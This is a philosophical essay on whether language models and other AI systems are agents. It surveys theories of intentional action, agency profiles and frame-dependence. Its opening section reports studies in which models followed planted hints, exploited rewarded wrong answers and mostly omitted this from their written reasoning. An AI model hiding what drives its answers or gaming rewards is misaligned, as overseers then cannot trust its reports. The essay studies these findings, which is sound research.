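The explanations given by the models that Miles Turpin and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the pattern that had influenced their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it in 39%.

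Researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that the training program rewarded. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Those experiments were designed to induce models to leave something out. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be giving its real reasons in both cases. By their count, GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on only 0.04%. The same Claude model did badly in the other study, but the two studies measure different failures. A model could give consistent answers while regularly leaving out part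 of what produced them.

A model's explanation of how it did something can differ from how it actually did it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them.

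### Reporting one's own states

Lindsey tested more directly whether models can detect their own states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's processing during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. It often did so before the concept had affected its output, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. In 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing, it never claimed to notice an injected thought.

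In another experiment, on intention itself, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he also injected activity for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. It seems to have checked the word against some record of what it had been about to say, a little like the shopper checking his basket against his list, except that the injection had altered the record.

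Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to choose between things like flats and holidays according to randomly generated preferences. The training examples contained only choices and never described the preferences. When the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave to each feature, the answers correlated with the true weights at about 0.5. Training on other examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. The models must have had some access to what was driving their choices, since they had no text to copy the weights from.

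Companies have since replaced all the models in these experiments, and newer ones may well report on themselves better. But the results for the older models refute the claim that a language model's reports about itself can only repeat what people say about themselves, and they also show how unreliable those models' reports were.

### What a mismatch shows

People misreport their reasons too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When asked to explain their choice, they often justified choosing the face they had rejected, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only that face had. Their explanations resemble the one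 Lindsey's model gave for "bread".

In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers gave wrong explanations for their choice of stockings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded from such experiments that people work out their reasons by interpreting themselves instead of observing their reasons directly, and that the result is often correct. Nobody concludes that the people in these experiments never act for reasons.

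On Davidson's theory, then, a false report of someone's reason does little to show that she didn't act for a reason. She acts for a reason if the right belief and desire cause her action, whatever she says about it later. The hint that Chen's models followed, the professor's opinion, was some evidence about the answer. One could say that the models acted on that evidence and then gave a different reason, like the man who visits his aunt for her money but talks about how fond he is of her.

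A mismatch matters more on Anscombe's account, where acting intentionally involves knowing what one is doing. Even there, it matters how common mistakes are. A person making tea can usually say that she is making tea and why, and the face experiment needed a conjuring trick to produce its errors. A model that wrongly explains how it adds is mistaken about an everyday task without being tricked. However, it does know that it is adding 36 and 59, and most people couldn't describe how their brains do sums either.

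Written reasoning also differs from a person's explanation because it comes before the answer and may help produce it. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, those steps must contribute to the answer. They are therefore worth reading, even though they may omit other things that mattered.

### Whether reasons have to be conscious

Some people would reject all this evidence because they think only a conscious being can act for a reason. This could mean the agent must be conscious of each reason it acts on. Davidson's cook and the adult driving to work are both counterexamples, unless we are willing to say that most of what people do in a day isn't intentional.

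Some scientists have argued that conscious intentions don't start our actions. Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge. A characteristic build-up of electrical activity in the brain began about a third of a second before they reported feeling the urge. But Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment instead of another. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that random fluctuations in brain activity determine the timing in such cases. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about actions people take for a reason.

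A more plausible requirement is that the agent be conscious in general, even if it isn't conscious of every reason. Sleepwalking seems to support this. In 1987 a Canadian called Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents and killed her mother, apparently while asleep. Although his behaviour looked organised, the courts acquitted him because he hadn't acted voluntarily. But sleepwalkers also lose much of their ability to respond to reasons. Parks had nothing against his mother-in-law, and he didn't take this into account. Since he lacked both consciousness and responsiveness to reasons, we can't tell from his case which absence made his behaviour involuntary.

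Intuitions about human cases are of limited use in judging an unconscious machine that responded well to reasons, because in humans consciousness and responsiveness to reasons usually occur together. Excluding such a machine requires an argument that beliefs or desires themselves depend on consciousness. Searle thought that a state only counts as mental if it could in principle become conscious. Others think that nothing can want anything unless some outcomes feel better to it than others. Functionalists reject both claims, and Davidson's three conditions do not include consciousness. On the evidence above, I think the requirement is more convincing for desire than for belief, because researchers have found states in language models that work rather like beliefs, but it is much less clear what would make an outcome matter to a model.

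### Verdicts on the test cases

A thermostat acts intentionally only in the most generous sense of the word. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but we can predict its behavior just as well by knowing how it works. A bacterium, like a thermostat, seems to have no separate states that could serve as a belief and a desire. If a bacterium is an agent, it must be for some other reason, such as the way it maintains itself.

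The chess engine has separate states of this kind, so Butlin's argument about acting for reasons applies to it. It also has intentions by Ward and colleagues' definition. If it sacrifices a bishop to expose the enemy king, but would have kept the bishop if the king would have been exposed anyway, it intended to expose the king. Someone who denies this has to rely on Searle's point about meaning or on a requirement of consciousness.

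A chat model answering one prompt has states that resemble beliefs and, at least when it writes a line of verse, plans. If functional states are enough for intentional action, some of its replies are intentional in a modest sense. The case is stronger for a language-model agent that works for hours, because it can write down what it is going to do and later correct its work against that plan. Its notes then guide its actions, as a shopper's list does, rather than just recording them, as a detective's would, though they may leave out some of what drives its behavior.

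The adult driving to work acts intentionally on every view, provided that her reasons don't have to be conscious at the time. The infant reaching for a toy is a harder case. Davidson would have denied that it has beliefs, because it has no language, while Anscombe could treat it like the cat. Nobody has shown that an infant of that age has the separate states that researchers have found in machines. On a strictly functional reading, there is therefore better evidence that a chess engine acts intentionally than that an infant does. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt that intentional action is what makes the infant an agent.

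## Fixed conditions or a profile of capacities

Longin argues that the established theories of agency are either too strict or too loose. Strict theories, which require beliefs and desires, exclude every machine and perhaps even an infant reaching for a toy. Loose ones require only a way to sense and affect the surroundings, so they count nearly every machine as an agent, including a thermostat. Neither kind helps to describe how one machine differs from another.

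Longin takes Davidson's theory as the strict one and argues that no current machine satisfies it, because a machine's internal states have only derived meaning. But the theory also fits people badly, since much of what adults do each day is automatic, and we readily credit children with actions even when they seem to lack the required mental states.

Longin uses the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 as his loose theory. On his reading, a program that diagnoses diseases and Sophia, a humanoid robot that talks to people, both qualify as agents, so the theory can't distinguish between them. Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude both, but that doesn't solve Longin's problem, because a theory on which no machine is an agent can't distinguish between machines either.

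### Ladders of agency

Longin proposes a scale with the loose theory at the bottom, Davidson's at the top, and other sets of conditions in between. For the middle, he suggests a minimal theory of mind, which Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly developed to explain how infants and chimpanzees keep track of what others believe without having the concept of belief. A creature with a minimal theory of mind can link a movement to its goal and register where someone last came across an object. If someone moves a toy while its owner is away, the creature expects the owner to look in the old place. In 2020, Longin thought that machines would have this ability only if people designed them for it.

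Language models soon complicated that picture. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of written problems about false beliefs, about as many as six-year-old children do, although nobody had designed it to. Tomer Ullman had found in 2023 that an earlier model failed after trivial changes to such problems, such as making a container transparent, so the ability may have been shallow. Either way, skill at tracking beliefs is an odd measure of agency, because a creature that lived alone could pursue complicated goals without it.

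According to Facal's summary of the IVADO symposium, Jeff Sebo presented a simpler account with three levels of agency. Minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with the environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associates most closely with adult humans, adds the ability to assess oneself and revise one's beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. Sebo thinks minimal agency may be enough to describe many living things, while the other two levels matter more for moral status and responsibility.

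Ranking agents on a ladder requires that anything on a high rung also has whatever the lower rungs require. This works fairly well for animals, but machines needn't develop in that order. A language model can write a competent criticism of its own reasoning, which looks like part of rational agency, yet it does nothing until someone prompts it. The ladder therefore offers no good way to decide whether the model ranks above or below a bacterium.

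### Dung's five dimensions

Dung gives up the single scale and describes each system by its position on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Enough for a minimal score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining some state in varied circumstances | Choosing by separate representations of what actions lead to and what those outcomes are worth |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour | Relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge, and developing new goals |
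| Efficacy | Changing its surroundings without a person carrying out each change | Acting on the physical world without help or supervision |
| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Making coherent plans over longer periods |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs that can serve as its own reasons | Reflecting on those reasons, then endorsing or revising them |

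Dung's test for minimal goal-directedness comes from Dennett's intentional stance. A chess engine passes the test, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no state that it keeps seeking. Dung uses "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy combined with some goal autonomy, excluding constitutive autonomy. Planning counts only if the system has learned it, so an insect's inherited routine doesn't count, however long and elaborate it is.

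The other four dimensions depend on goal-directedness. A robot that moves at random may run unaided and knock over furniture, but it has no goal, so Dung doesn't regard it as an agent. Otherwise, a system can score high on one dimension and low on another. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has little efficacy but scores high on the other dimensions.

Dung also explains what it would mean for one system simply to have more agency than another. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of A and B on dimension i, then A has more agency than B when

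aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i.

This rule leaves many pairs unranked. A bacterium starts its own movements, which a chat model doesn't do, but training may have taught the chat model to work towards later results, which a bacterium never learns to do. If scores were random and independent, with no ties, the probability that one of two systems would beat the other on all five dimensions would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. With eight dimensions, it would be 1 in 128. Real abilities are often correlated, so more pairs can be ranked than this suggests, but each added dimension still reduces the number.

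### Where decision-making goes

Chai and Railton, in the July 2026 version of their paper, divide agency differently, into seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, detects dust (representation) and has the goal of a clean floor (goal-directedness). Expectation combines the two by giving a value to each possible action, such as starting now or waiting. Decision-making is selecting one of these actions and starting it. Autonomy is the ability to use the other six capacities without outside control. Chai and Railton's capacities are therefore more closely connected than Dung's dimensions, which depend on minimal goal-directedness but are otherwise independent of one another.

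Decision-making is worth listing separately because a system can estimate outcomes without choosing between them. A navigation app estimates how long each route will take, so it has something like expectation, but the driver picks the route. A system can also choose without estimating value, and Chai and Railton allow for this by letting a system select on "other criteria". Dung does not list choosing separately. Instead, choosing by comparing outcomes raises a system's goal-directedness, and making a series of connected choices raises its planning score.

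In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile AI agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which is the range of tasks a system can handle. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5, and the autonomy levels come from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At autonomy level 3, a system does most tasks independently but still needs a person's input for critical decisions. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight dimensions: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity, structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. The table shows how each scheme treats the three usual marks of an agent.

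| Scheme | Autonomy | Decision-making | Intentional action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung | Separate | Part of goal-directedness and planning | Separate |
| Chai and Railton | Separate | Separate | Not among the seven |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Separate | Mostly part of autonomy | Left out, since agents needn't have human-like mental states |
| Sebo | Part of minimal agency | Not listed | The middle level |
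| Crook | Separate | Not listed | Divided between goal-directedness and reflexivity |

Only Chai and Railton treat decision-making as a separate capacity. The other schemes describe what goes into deciding or how much of it people have handed over to the system.

### One model with two profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare ChatGPT-3.5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet connected to tools. They rate Claude one level higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and the two equally on generality. Newer models have since replaced both. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools, because the models were different.

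To separate the two approaches, suppose a programmer whose website keeps crashing pastes an error message into a chat window, and a language model suggests a repair in a single reply. Another programmer with the same problem connects the same model to his files and a command line, tells it to fix the site, and leaves it to work for three hours. Dung holds that language models without such additions lack autonomy and efficacy. The remaining scores are rough judgements based on Dung's criteria.

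| Dimension | Chat model, one prompt | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Low | Medium |
| Autonomy | None | Low to medium |
| Efficacy | None | Medium |
| Planning | Low | Medium to high |
| Intentionality | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps slightly higher |

**Goal-directedness.** Dung thinks that we can best predict a language model by treating accurate text prediction as its goal, so the chat model gets a low score instead of none. A single reply involves few setbacks, but the agent meets many. If its first repair fails a test, it tries another, and if a file is missing, it searches for it. A high score would require goal-directed control. Adding a loop doesn't change how the network represents outcomes, but it lets the agent use notes as a substitute. If the agent writes down three possible repairs, what each would lead to and how good that would be, and then picks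 the best, its notes represent the options, their outcomes and their value separately.

**Autonomy.** The chat model waits for a prompt. The agent also needs an instruction to begin, but then each step leads to the next. If the programmer schedules it to look for faults every night, it will start on problems nobody has mentioned to it. Dung's example of high autonomy is a cat, which gains new preferences over its lifetime. Keeping notes on past repairs, as the agent does, shows far less autonomy.

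**Efficacy.** The chat model's advice changes the website only if the programmer follows it, whereas the agent edits the files itself. Dung gives low scores for acting in virtual environments and high scores for acting on the physical world without supervision. A website fits neither description well, because it exists only on computers but an agent that deletes its customer records does real damage.

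**Planning.** The chat model can prepare for what comes later in its reply, but it can't check whether its repair worked and build on the result. Dung considers a chatbot severely limited in long-term planning if it carries nothing from one conversation to the next. The agent's later steps, by contrast, depend on what it found hours earlier.

**Intentionality.** Any belief-like states are in the network, which is the same in both cases. Doubts about whether a model's written reasons are its real ones also apply to both. The agent has more chances to reread its reasons and change its plan, which might justify a slightly higher score.

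By Dung's rule, the agent has more agency than the chat model, and all of the difference comes from tools, memory and permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise note that the same underlying model's profile changes with its tools and with how people deploy it. How much agency a language model has therefore depends on what people have built around it.

### Who picks the dimensions

Dung attributes no efficacy to a plain chat model, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 for efficacy because its replies influence what people think and do. They agree about what the program does but disagree about whether changing someone's mind counts as affecting the world. A general who directs a battle entirely by giving orders is an awkward case for Dung's definition, since everything he achieves there goes through other people.

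Leaving a dimension out can matter even more. Dung wants an account that doesn't depend on a system's origin or material, and includes no dimension for self-maintenance. Such a dimension would be compatible with that aim, because a machine could in principle maintain itself. Crook includes self-maintenance as one part of embodiment. Barandiaran, who suggested at the IVADO symposium that current AI is intelligence without agency, could accept neither approach, because he thinks every agent must maintain itself and high scores on other dimensions can't make up for failing to do so.

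Some researchers have tried to make the selection more systematic. Crook collected properties from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI research and merged those that overlapped, but concedes that the result is far from perfect. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also arrived at eight dimensions, using criteria such as avoiding overlap and keeping the number small. Another criterion is that the scheme should group together systems with similar levels of agency, which one can't check without already knowing how much agency the systems have.

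Dung defends the five dimensions on the grounds that they are useful, and assumes from the start that artificial systems could be agents, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe how they differ in agency. This is a weak argument against a sceptic. Anandi Hattiangadi, who denies that language models are agents, could accept nearly every score in the table above and take them to show only how closely a program resembles an agent. The dispute may not matter much for safety, since a program that carries out a harmful plan for three hours is dangerous whether or not it is an agent. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to base a claim about the program's moral status on its agency.

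### Yes-or-no questions

Dung's account does give a yes-or-no answer, since it counts a system as an agent if it is at least minimally goal-directed. The chat model then qualifies despite scoring zero on two dimensions. A thermostat may qualify too, because it keeps restoring a set temperature, unless ascribing a goal to it adds nothing to our predictions. Chai and Railton also see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. These standards are nearly as loose as the theory Longin complained about. The profile solves his problem by describing how the systems that qualify differ.

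Courts can't always rely on a profile alone, because they have to decide whether a defendant is liable. The law often sets a sharp threshold on something gradual, and its placement is partly a choice. Children become criminally responsible at 10 in England and at 14 in Germany, even though children in the two countries don't differ in maturity by four years. A legislature could similarly choose a dimension of agency and set a threshold on it, but the profile wouldn't determine which dimension or what threshold. Longin suggests that if artificial systems counted as agents, they could be moral agents and bear responsibility. They would need much more than minimal agency for that, since bacteria have minimal agency but aren't to blame for infections.

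Liability may not depend on the machine's agency. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, without having to decide how agentic the chatbot was.

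Profiles are more useful for rules whose requirements vary by degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend periodic review for systems with little autonomy, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the system for those with high autonomy. But a profile describes what a system can do in general, not whether it acted on a particular occasion. If a driver swerves into a cyclist, her high scores on a capacity profile don't show whether she turned the wheel or had a seizure.

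### Whether agency can be measured

The levels in these schemes only put systems in order. Nothing shows that the step from level 1 to level 2 of autonomy is as large as the step from 3 to 4, or that a level of autonomy is equivalent to a level of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-cornered shape, but a bigger shape doesn't necessarily mean more agency, because the area depends on the order of the axes. AlphaGo scores 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. With the axes at right angles in that order, its shape has an area of 5. If efficacy and goal complexity swap places, the area is 6.

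Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score also combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. A robot with slight influence on the physical world and a program with complete control of a simulated one both get 3. Connecting a program to a real power grid instead of a simulated one would raise its score even if the program worked in the same way. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to guide judgments about risk, but it is a strange reason to consider the program more of an agent.

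The anthropologist Laura Ahearn argues that researchers should describe different kinds of agency and how particular societies shape them, rather than try to measure agency, which she says isn't a quantity. In a Nepali village where she did fieldwork, young women learned to read and write and began exchanging love letters. Elopements became more common and arranged marriages declined. A woman who eloped had chosen her husband, but she could expect less help from her parents if the marriage went badly. Asking whether she had more agency than her mother would miss most of what had changed. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes many case studies in which people's ability to exercise agency, and the value they place on it, vary with the social and historical setting.

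Profiles partly meet this objection, since they separate kinds of ability and leave many pairs unranked. Ahearn's point still counts against adding up the scores. It also casts doubt on putting reflection on one's own reasons at the top of a scale meant for everyone. Participants at the IVADO symposium asked whether that ideal reflects one culture's idea of a person. Ahearn's point has less force against measuring a single capacity. For example, researchers can devalue an outcome and see whether a program's choice changes, and the result doesn't depend on how a society thinks about choice.

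## Which thing is the agent

Suppose an airline's chatbot introduces itself as Sam and tells a customer the wrong refund policy. The agent that made the mistake could be the trained network, the program that runs it, the character Sam, or the airline. Each would score differently on planning or autonomy. Whether a candidate counts as an agent also depends on how people describe it, because the same program can seem to change its habits or to follow one rule throughout.

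### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, advise people to say what they are observing before arguing about what a system is. An observable is a variable with a definite set of possible values and a stated meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light, which can be red, amber or green. A level of abstraction is a finite set of observables. A wine buyer needs a level that includes price and vintage, while a taster needs one that includes acidity and colour.

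In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders give three conditions for being an agent at a given level of abstraction. A system is interactive if it changes state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state. Autonomy in this sense is very weak, since even a ticking clock has it.

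A program sends Tom a joke or a news story at eight every morning. On Monday he deletes a joke. On Tuesday he opens a news story, and the program keeps sending news for the rest of the week. Tom can observe the time, the kind of message and what he does with it. At this level the program is interactive, because deleting the joke changed what it sent, and autonomous, because it sends messages unprompted. It also seems adaptable, because its rule changed between Monday and Tuesday from sending a joke at eight to sending news.

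In the source code, the program keeps a score for each kind of message, starting at 2 for jokes and 1 for news, and sends the kind with the higher score. It adds 2 when Tom opens a message and subtracts 2 when he deletes one. Tom deleted Monday's joke, so jokes drop to 0 while news stays at 1, and Tuesday's message is news. At a level that includes the scores, the rule has been the same all week and only the scores have changed. The program isn't adaptable at this level, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders reach the same two verdicts about learning software in general. They count it as an agent at the level that suits a customer who can't see the code, but not at the level that suits someone who can.

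An observer who knows all of the program's code can still count the scores as part of its rule, in which case the rule did change on Monday. Observers have the same choice when they describe people. A neuroscientist with a complete description of Tom's brain might find that it obeys the same physical laws every day of his life, but nobody would conclude that Tom never learns. The fact that a program runs on fixed rules is therefore a poor reason to deny that it adapts.

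A bigger worry is that almost anything meets the three conditions at some level. Floridi and Sanders say a stone isn't interactive when watched for ten seconds from ten metres away, but is over a long period, because it erodes. A pendulum looks autonomous to an observer who ignores gravity and air resistance. On their account, it becomes adaptable when she includes air resistance, and interactive when she also notices the whistling sound it makes.

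The right level depends partly on what people want to know. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It asks whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Tom's level doesn't help answer that question, because none of its variables represents anything the designer did.

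In *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2025), Floridi argues that AI is a new form of agency, not a form of intelligence, because very different kinds of system can have agency, including some that understand nothing. This follows fairly easily from the 2004 conditions, which don't mention mental states. Anandi Hattiangadi, by contrast, treats a lack of beliefs and intentions as a reason to deny that language models are agents.

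### Four conditions and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every part of agency depends on a prior choice by the observer. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition into four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. The observer has to make a choice before checking each condition, and the four choices together make up a reference frame.

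The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from Niels Bohr, a person feels her way through a dark room with a stick, which can count as part of her or as an object in the room. Nan Jiang gives the example of a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and the random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Jiang showed that the best policy can depend on which boundary we choose.

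For example, suppose the program faces a red door half the time and a green door the other half. Turning left earns 1 point at the red door and nothing at the green one, and turning right does the reverse. If the agent is the whole network, its best policy distinguishes the doors and earns 1 point every time. But if the agent is only the last layers and the early layers discard colour, it receives the same signal at both doors, so no policy can earn more than 0.5 points on average.

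This doesn't yet show that agency is relative. A man holding a suitcase weighs more than the man alone, but that doesn't make weight relative, because these are two different things. Likewise, the whole network and its last layers may be two candidates with different properties. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case for this reason, and rest their argument on all four conditions.

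The second condition is that the system must be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. Abel and colleagues say that whether a system meets it depends on which variables a causal model includes, and Kenton and colleagues had already said the same of their own test for agents. If a model of Tom's program has a separate variable for the computer's clock, the clock causes the eight o'clock message and the program only reacts, but if the model leaves the clock out, the program seems to send the message unprompted.

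Any behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it's a rock. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. If the reward is always zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with pursuing that reward. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as preferring simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.

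Needing a principle doesn't make the choice of principle arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues call it that. Scientists also need a principle to choose between the infinitely many curves that pass through any finite set of measurements, yet they don't regard a straight line and a zigzag through the same five points as equally good guesses about the sixth.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count, and the two descriptions of Tom's program differ on the same point. A policy that turns left at red doors and right at green ones is adaptive if any difference in output is enough, but not if the policy itself has to change.

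### Relative or arbitrary

Velocity also depends on a frame. If a woman walks forward at 1 metre per second through a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Her velocity still isn't a matter of opinion, because there is one right answer in each frame, and adding or subtracting 30 converts between them. Some facts are the same in both frames, such as how fast she is approaching another passenger.

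Agency is similar in that, once someone has fixed all four commitments, there is a right answer about whether a system meets the conditions. But nobody has a rule for converting verdicts between frames. Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof of their claim to future work.

Another difference is that the train and the ground are equally good frames, whereas some ways of describing a system leave out things that matter. Floridi and Sanders imagine someone watching a chess game who can see which column each piece is in but not which row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer who sees only rows is just as confused, but together the two can reconstruct the game. So levels can be ranked, for example by how well they use the available data and how well they explain and predict. Floridi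 and Sanders call this pluralism without relativism.

Abel and colleagues suggest that frames might be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power. By that standard, a frame that gives the rock the goal of convincing people that it's a rock would rank very low, because the goal doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the rock's weight and hardness. In cases like Tom's program, where two useful descriptions disagree, agency is still relative, but not arbitrary. There may also be facts about agency that hold in every useful frame. It's hard to think of a useful frame in which the wall is the source of its own collapse, or in which an adult crossing the street isn't acting.

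Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspectives instead of systems. They propose looking at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes. A Class I system has no memory and maps inputs directly to outputs. A Class II system has a memory but handles its inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III the rule itself changes:

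Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here I is the input, R is the output, T is the rule and ε is random noise. G determines how each output changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues consider Class III necessary but not sufficient for agency.

They illustrate the difference between Classes II and III with simulations of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier. When they applied a regular wave of voltage, the plot of current against voltage kept tracing the same loop. They then simulated a version that adjusts its sensitivity based on its average past activity, and the loop gradually drifted. They put the first version in Class II and the second in Class III.

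Anyone could measure that drift, but the classification still depends on a frame. The second component's sensitivity changes according to fixed equations, just as the first one's resistance does. It belongs in Class III only if its sensitivity is treated as part of its rule rather than part of its memory. Kagan and colleagues also place on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same kind, in Class II. Both placements could be right about different devices, so "a thermostat" is not yet a definite candidate. A thermostat with a single switching point has no memory, but one that switches on at 18° and off at 20° does, since what it does at 19° depends on whether it last switched on or off.

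Language models are just as hard to classify. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, which suggests Class II. But Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks under Class III, and a trained recurrent network usually has fixed weights too. If Class III requires only that earlier outputs affect how a system handles later inputs, a language model qualifies, because the text it generates becomes part of its input.

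### Five candidates in a language model

People who ask whether a language model is an agent may be asking about any of at least five things. These differ in how likely they are to meet the three usual criteria for agency, which are autonomy (here meaning operational autonomy), intentional action and decision-making.

| Candidate | Works on its own | Makes decisions | Acts intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
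| The trained weights | No, a stored file does nothing | No, copies may choose opposite things at once | No, though they store what belief-like states need |
| One running instance | Until its reply ends | Perhaps, if it compares outcomes | In a modest sense, with short plans |
| The character it presents | Only as far as the instance does | Sometimes only in the story | Has stated reasons, which may not be the real ones |
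| The model with its tools | For hours | The strongest case | The strongest case, since its notes can guide it |
| A group of instances | For as long as some members run | Yes, if it has a way to combine their views | Perhaps, if members act on a shared plan |

**The weights.** A company can run thousands of copies of the same weights at once. If two copies play chess against each other, one is trying to win as White and the other as Black. If the weights were the agent, they would be trying to both win and lose the same game. It makes more sense to say that each running copy, or instance, is trying to win its game, and to attribute general tendencies to the weights, such as a habit of opening with the king's pawn.

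A **running instance** is the model at work on one conversation. It isn't a particular piece of hardware, because one machine can handle many conversations at once and a conversation can move between machines. The activity that represented "rabbit" before the model wrote its line of verse occurred in an instance. A user can copy a conversation and continue it in two ways, so that two instances share a past. People don't divide like this, but dividing doesn't seem to stop either instance from acting afterwards.

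**The character.** If a user asks for a play about a villain who wants to poison the king, the villain has that desire, but the instance and the weights may not. The character that a chat model presents by default is less obviously fictional. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues discussed a game of twenty questions in which a model says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Unless the model first wrote the object in private notes, it may never have settled on one, even though the character claims to have had one in mind throughout.

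On Dennett's view, the character is still a serious candidate for being the agent, since a user may predict Sam's replies best by thinking about what Sam wants. A functionalist would look for the states that produce the replies, and those states are in the instance. A functionalist and a follower of Dennett can therefore agree that there is an agent but disagree about which thing it is.

**The model with its tools.** This candidate also includes the program that runs the model in a loop, and often a file of notes. If the notes are outside the agent, editing them helps it meet Barandiaran and colleagues' asymmetry condition. If they are inside, the agent has a plan that lasts for hours, whereas without them it has to work out at each step what it was doing. Someone who argues that the system is an agent should keep the boundary in one place, rather than move it to suit each criterion. If engineers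 replace the model halfway through a task but keep the notes, whether the same agent continues depends on whether it is identified by its plan or by its weights.

### People with tools and people in groups

Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised the same question about people in 1998. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, much as other people consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook holds some of his beliefs. If they are right, keeping part of its memory in a file doesn't count against a language-model agent.

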